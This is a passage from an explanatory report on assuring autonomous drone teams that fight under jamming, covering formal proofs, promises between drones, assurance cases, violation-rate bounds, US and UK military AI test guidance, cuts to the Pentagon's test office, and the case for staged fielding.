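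Whether a program can produce a proof at all can depend on timing. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (2017) examines robots that move around a ring with any number of positions. If the robots act in rounds, a program can always determine whether they avoid a forbidden arrangement. If each robot acts at its own pace, the paper shows this only for a restricted class of designs. Regardless of timing, no program can determine for every design whether the robots will reach a desired arrangement. Drones under jamming act at their own pace, sometimes on outdated observations, so a proof that assumes rounds doesn't apply to them.

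Proofs about coordination usually assume that sensing is correct. A proof that no drone fires before it identifies the launcher may hold for the software even if the drone has mistaken a lorry for the launcher. Engineers can include a bounded position error in a proof, but they have to get the bound from flights. They seldom have a bound for mistaken identity, only an error rate on the vehicles that testers have shown the detector.

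### Promises between drones

Engineers can set a requirement for each drone and prove that meeting all of them satisfies the team's rule, rather than proving something about the whole team at once. For example, requiring drone 2 to stay below 900 metres and drone 5 to stay above 1,000 prevents them from colliding, without either needing the other's position. If a supplier later replaces drone 5's software, engineers need to check only that the new version still meets drone 5's requirement.

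Promises that depend on each other need more care. If drone 2 promises to give way as long as drone 5 does, and drone 5 promises the same in return, both promises hold even if neither drone gives way. The standard fix is to order the promises in time. Both drones start at a safe distance, and each promises to keep a safe distance at the next step if the other has kept its promise so far. Neither drone can then be the first to break its promise, so both always keep a safe distance.

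Jamming limits which promises are useful. If drone 5 promises to leave the corridor at drone 2's request, that promise gives no protection when jamming blocks the request. A promise to leave at 01:40 still protects drone 2, as long as drone 5's clock is right. For a team that may lose contact, each promise should depend only on things that the drone making it can measure or has stored.

### Building an assurance case

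An assurance case is a written argument that links a specific claim to its evidence and assumptions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that the main claim identify the software version, tasks, operating conditions, authority and acceptable risk. "The drones obey the rules of engagement" is too vague. A usable claim is that six drones running software version 2 with the approved files, out of contact for up to 70 minutes, will break a strike limit in fewer than one mission in 100.

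*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) offers a way to label the evidence. Written for engineers who use AI in safety-critical work, it distinguishes mathematical proof, data, decisions by people with the authority to make them, and engineering assumptions that have support but no proof. Only a proof settles a condition completely. Applied to the six drones, the labels might look like this:

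| Part of the claim | Evidence | Kind | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas keep the team to two strikes | The argument about strike rights | Proof | An assumption about messages or restarts |
| The software follows the quota design | Code review, and tests with restarts and duplicate messages | Engineering assumption | A fault that nobody tried to trigger |
| Munitions stay out of the no-strike area | Flights with range radar, and simulations that match them | Data | Worse drift than any flight had |
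| The drones attack only approved targets | Trials with real lorries and launchers | Data | A new decoy |
| Each drone carries the right file | A check before launch that a named officer signs | Human decision | A check in a hurry |

The crew can also use the table to decide which tests to run. Hundreds of flights to confirm that quotas add up to two would be a waste, but a few dozen bench tests with duplicate messages could expose a false assumption in the proof.

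Testers can add the rates for the separate causes. The chance that at least one cause produces a violation can't exceed that sum, even if the causes are related. If the limits are 0.4% for position errors, 0.4% for mistaken targets and 0.1% for wrong files, the total is at most 0.9%, which fits within the claim. But if each figure is a separate 95% bound, the chance that at least one of them is too low can be as high as 15%. To be 95% confident in the total, testers need a higher confidence level for each bound, which takes more runs.

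Monitoring keeps the case up to date after the drones enter service. If the case assumes that position drifts by at most 30 metres per minute and a drone returns after drifting at 45 metres per minute, the claim is no longer valid, even if the munition landed in the right place. During a mission without contact, only the drone can detect such a problem, and only if it gets a position fix or some other independent measurement.

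### What official guidance asks for

DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024, leaves testers to define what makes a test adequate. It sets no minimum number of runs and no tolerable violation rate. It does require testers to combine live, virtual and constructive tests so they can explore failures safely, and to record unexpected or emergent behaviour. Test plans must cover retesting when models change, and programmes need a plan to monitor the system in service. Testers must also support ways to disengage a fielded system or return it to an earlier version.

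The manual focuses mainly on software that learns from labelled examples, such as a typical vehicle detector. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, until test procedures for them mature. It therefore wouldn't cover a drone team that learned its tactics through reinforcement learning or used a language model to plan its missions, although Directive 3000.09's testing rules would still apply to the team as a weapon.

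Pentagon manuals specify what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The developmental-test office published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) in September. The second covers the challenges of testing systems with few or no human operators. The office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

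The American documents are probably still in force, though there is little evidence for this. In early 2026, DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* page still presented the manual, and a page on the *DT&E of Software Guidebook* still listed the February guidebook.

Britain's rules, set out in the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), are more explicit about the limits of a system's abilities. Teams must demonstrate the AI across its intended operating conditions, including the boundaries and realistic edge cases, and must show that it behaves safely when inputs fall outside them. After an update, they must test old behaviours as well as new ones. If they tested the AI in a different environment from the one where it will serve, they must analyse and mitigate the differences. A team that has flown only with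 simulated jamming would have to do this for the differences between simulated and real jamming. JSP 936 also states that some applications will present too much risk for the assurance process to handle, and that AI must not be adopted for them.

The current version of JSP 936 dates from November 2024 and is meant to be reviewed at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. There is no public sign of a replacement. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence described JSP 936 as its principal policy framework for AI, but the publication's cover note calls it in many ways an "aiming point" because supporting tools are unfinished. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* says that JSP 936's monitoring duties haven't yet become concrete terms in contracts. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an automated summary of a 2026 report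 by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, says they found eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including the adequacy of evidence.

### A smaller test office

DOT&E oversees the American services' operational tests, and by law no weapon can go into full production without its sign-off, CBS News reports. Its director can also order the extra tests of new operating states under Directive 3000.09.

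In May 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. News reports give higher starting figures, up to 126 positions, but also show a fall to 30.

The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to GAO. Roughly, the load rose from three programmes per position to almost six just after the cuts, then fell to just under four by January. Some of the positions are administrative, so each analyst's load is heavier than these averages.

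For drone teams, the loss of expertise may matter more than the loss of headcount. Officers who assess programmes told GAO that they had been assigned programmes outside their field, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Electronic warfare was among the fields with gaps, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A reviewer who doesn't know how radios behave under jamming is less likely to ask whether the crew ever cut a real link. The officers also feared that the services could use a fast-track acquisition route to avoid some operational tests.

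In his memo, Hegseth called much of the work of the Pentagon's testing-oversight office redundant, and he expected the staff cuts to save $300 million a year. Former officials disagreed about the damage. Some, in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), expected weaker second opinions but perhaps no effect on safety, since the services still run the tests. Others, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, warned of losing an independent check, even if weapons arrived sooner. A second opinion matters a good deal for a claim that a drone team obeys its limits, because the first often comes from the company that sells the drones or the service that wants them.

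### The case for fielding sooner

Delay also has drawbacks. While a crew flies its 300 runs, soldiers go without a weapon that might protect them, and the enemy changes its jammers. A test range also can't reproduce a real front. If units fly 500 missions a month, they will meet more conditions in a week than a test crew does in a year. Jin and Kapusta (2025), from the Pentagon and the research organisation MITRE, propose an assurance framework meant to get effective AI into service quickly without overlooking critical risks, and to continue oversight once the AI is in use.

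A drone team should also be compared with the alternative, which may be worse, rather than held to perfection. JSP 936 allows developers to argue that an AI system adds no more risk than the technology or human decision it replaces. If artillery would hit something unapproved in 3% of similar missions, a drone team with an upper bound of 1% on the same rate is an improvement.

That comparison needs a measured rate for the artillery, which may not exist. It also depends on how often commanders use each weapon. If drones are so cheap that commanders order 1,000 missions instead of 100, a 1% rate means ten violations, compared with three from the artillery.

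The stronger reply is that learning in use works only for faults that somebody notices. Units notice quickly when drones miss or lose their link, but they may never learn of a wrong strike. A fault in shared software also reaches every team at once. If the true violation rate is 5% per run, the first violation on a range would come after about 20 runs on average and hurt nobody. In the field, at 500 missions a month, the same software would cause about 25 violations in the first month.

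Cheaper test flights would ease the conflict, because a crew that can afford to crash a small drone over empty land can cut the real link more often. The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the Pentagon broaden its test-safety policies to suit AI-enabled and autonomous systems and make testing more efficient.

Commanders could also field the team in stages. At first it would fly over the front unarmed and record which targets it would have attacked, when and with whose approval. The drones would face real jamming and usually return with their logs, which analysts could compare with other reconnaissance. The commander could then allow strikes on fixed targets during short losses of contact, and extend the time as the evidence grows. Because unarmed flights destroy nothing, they don't test whether the drones can tell a wreck from a working launcher after a teammate's strike. The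 crew still has to test that with live munitions on a range.
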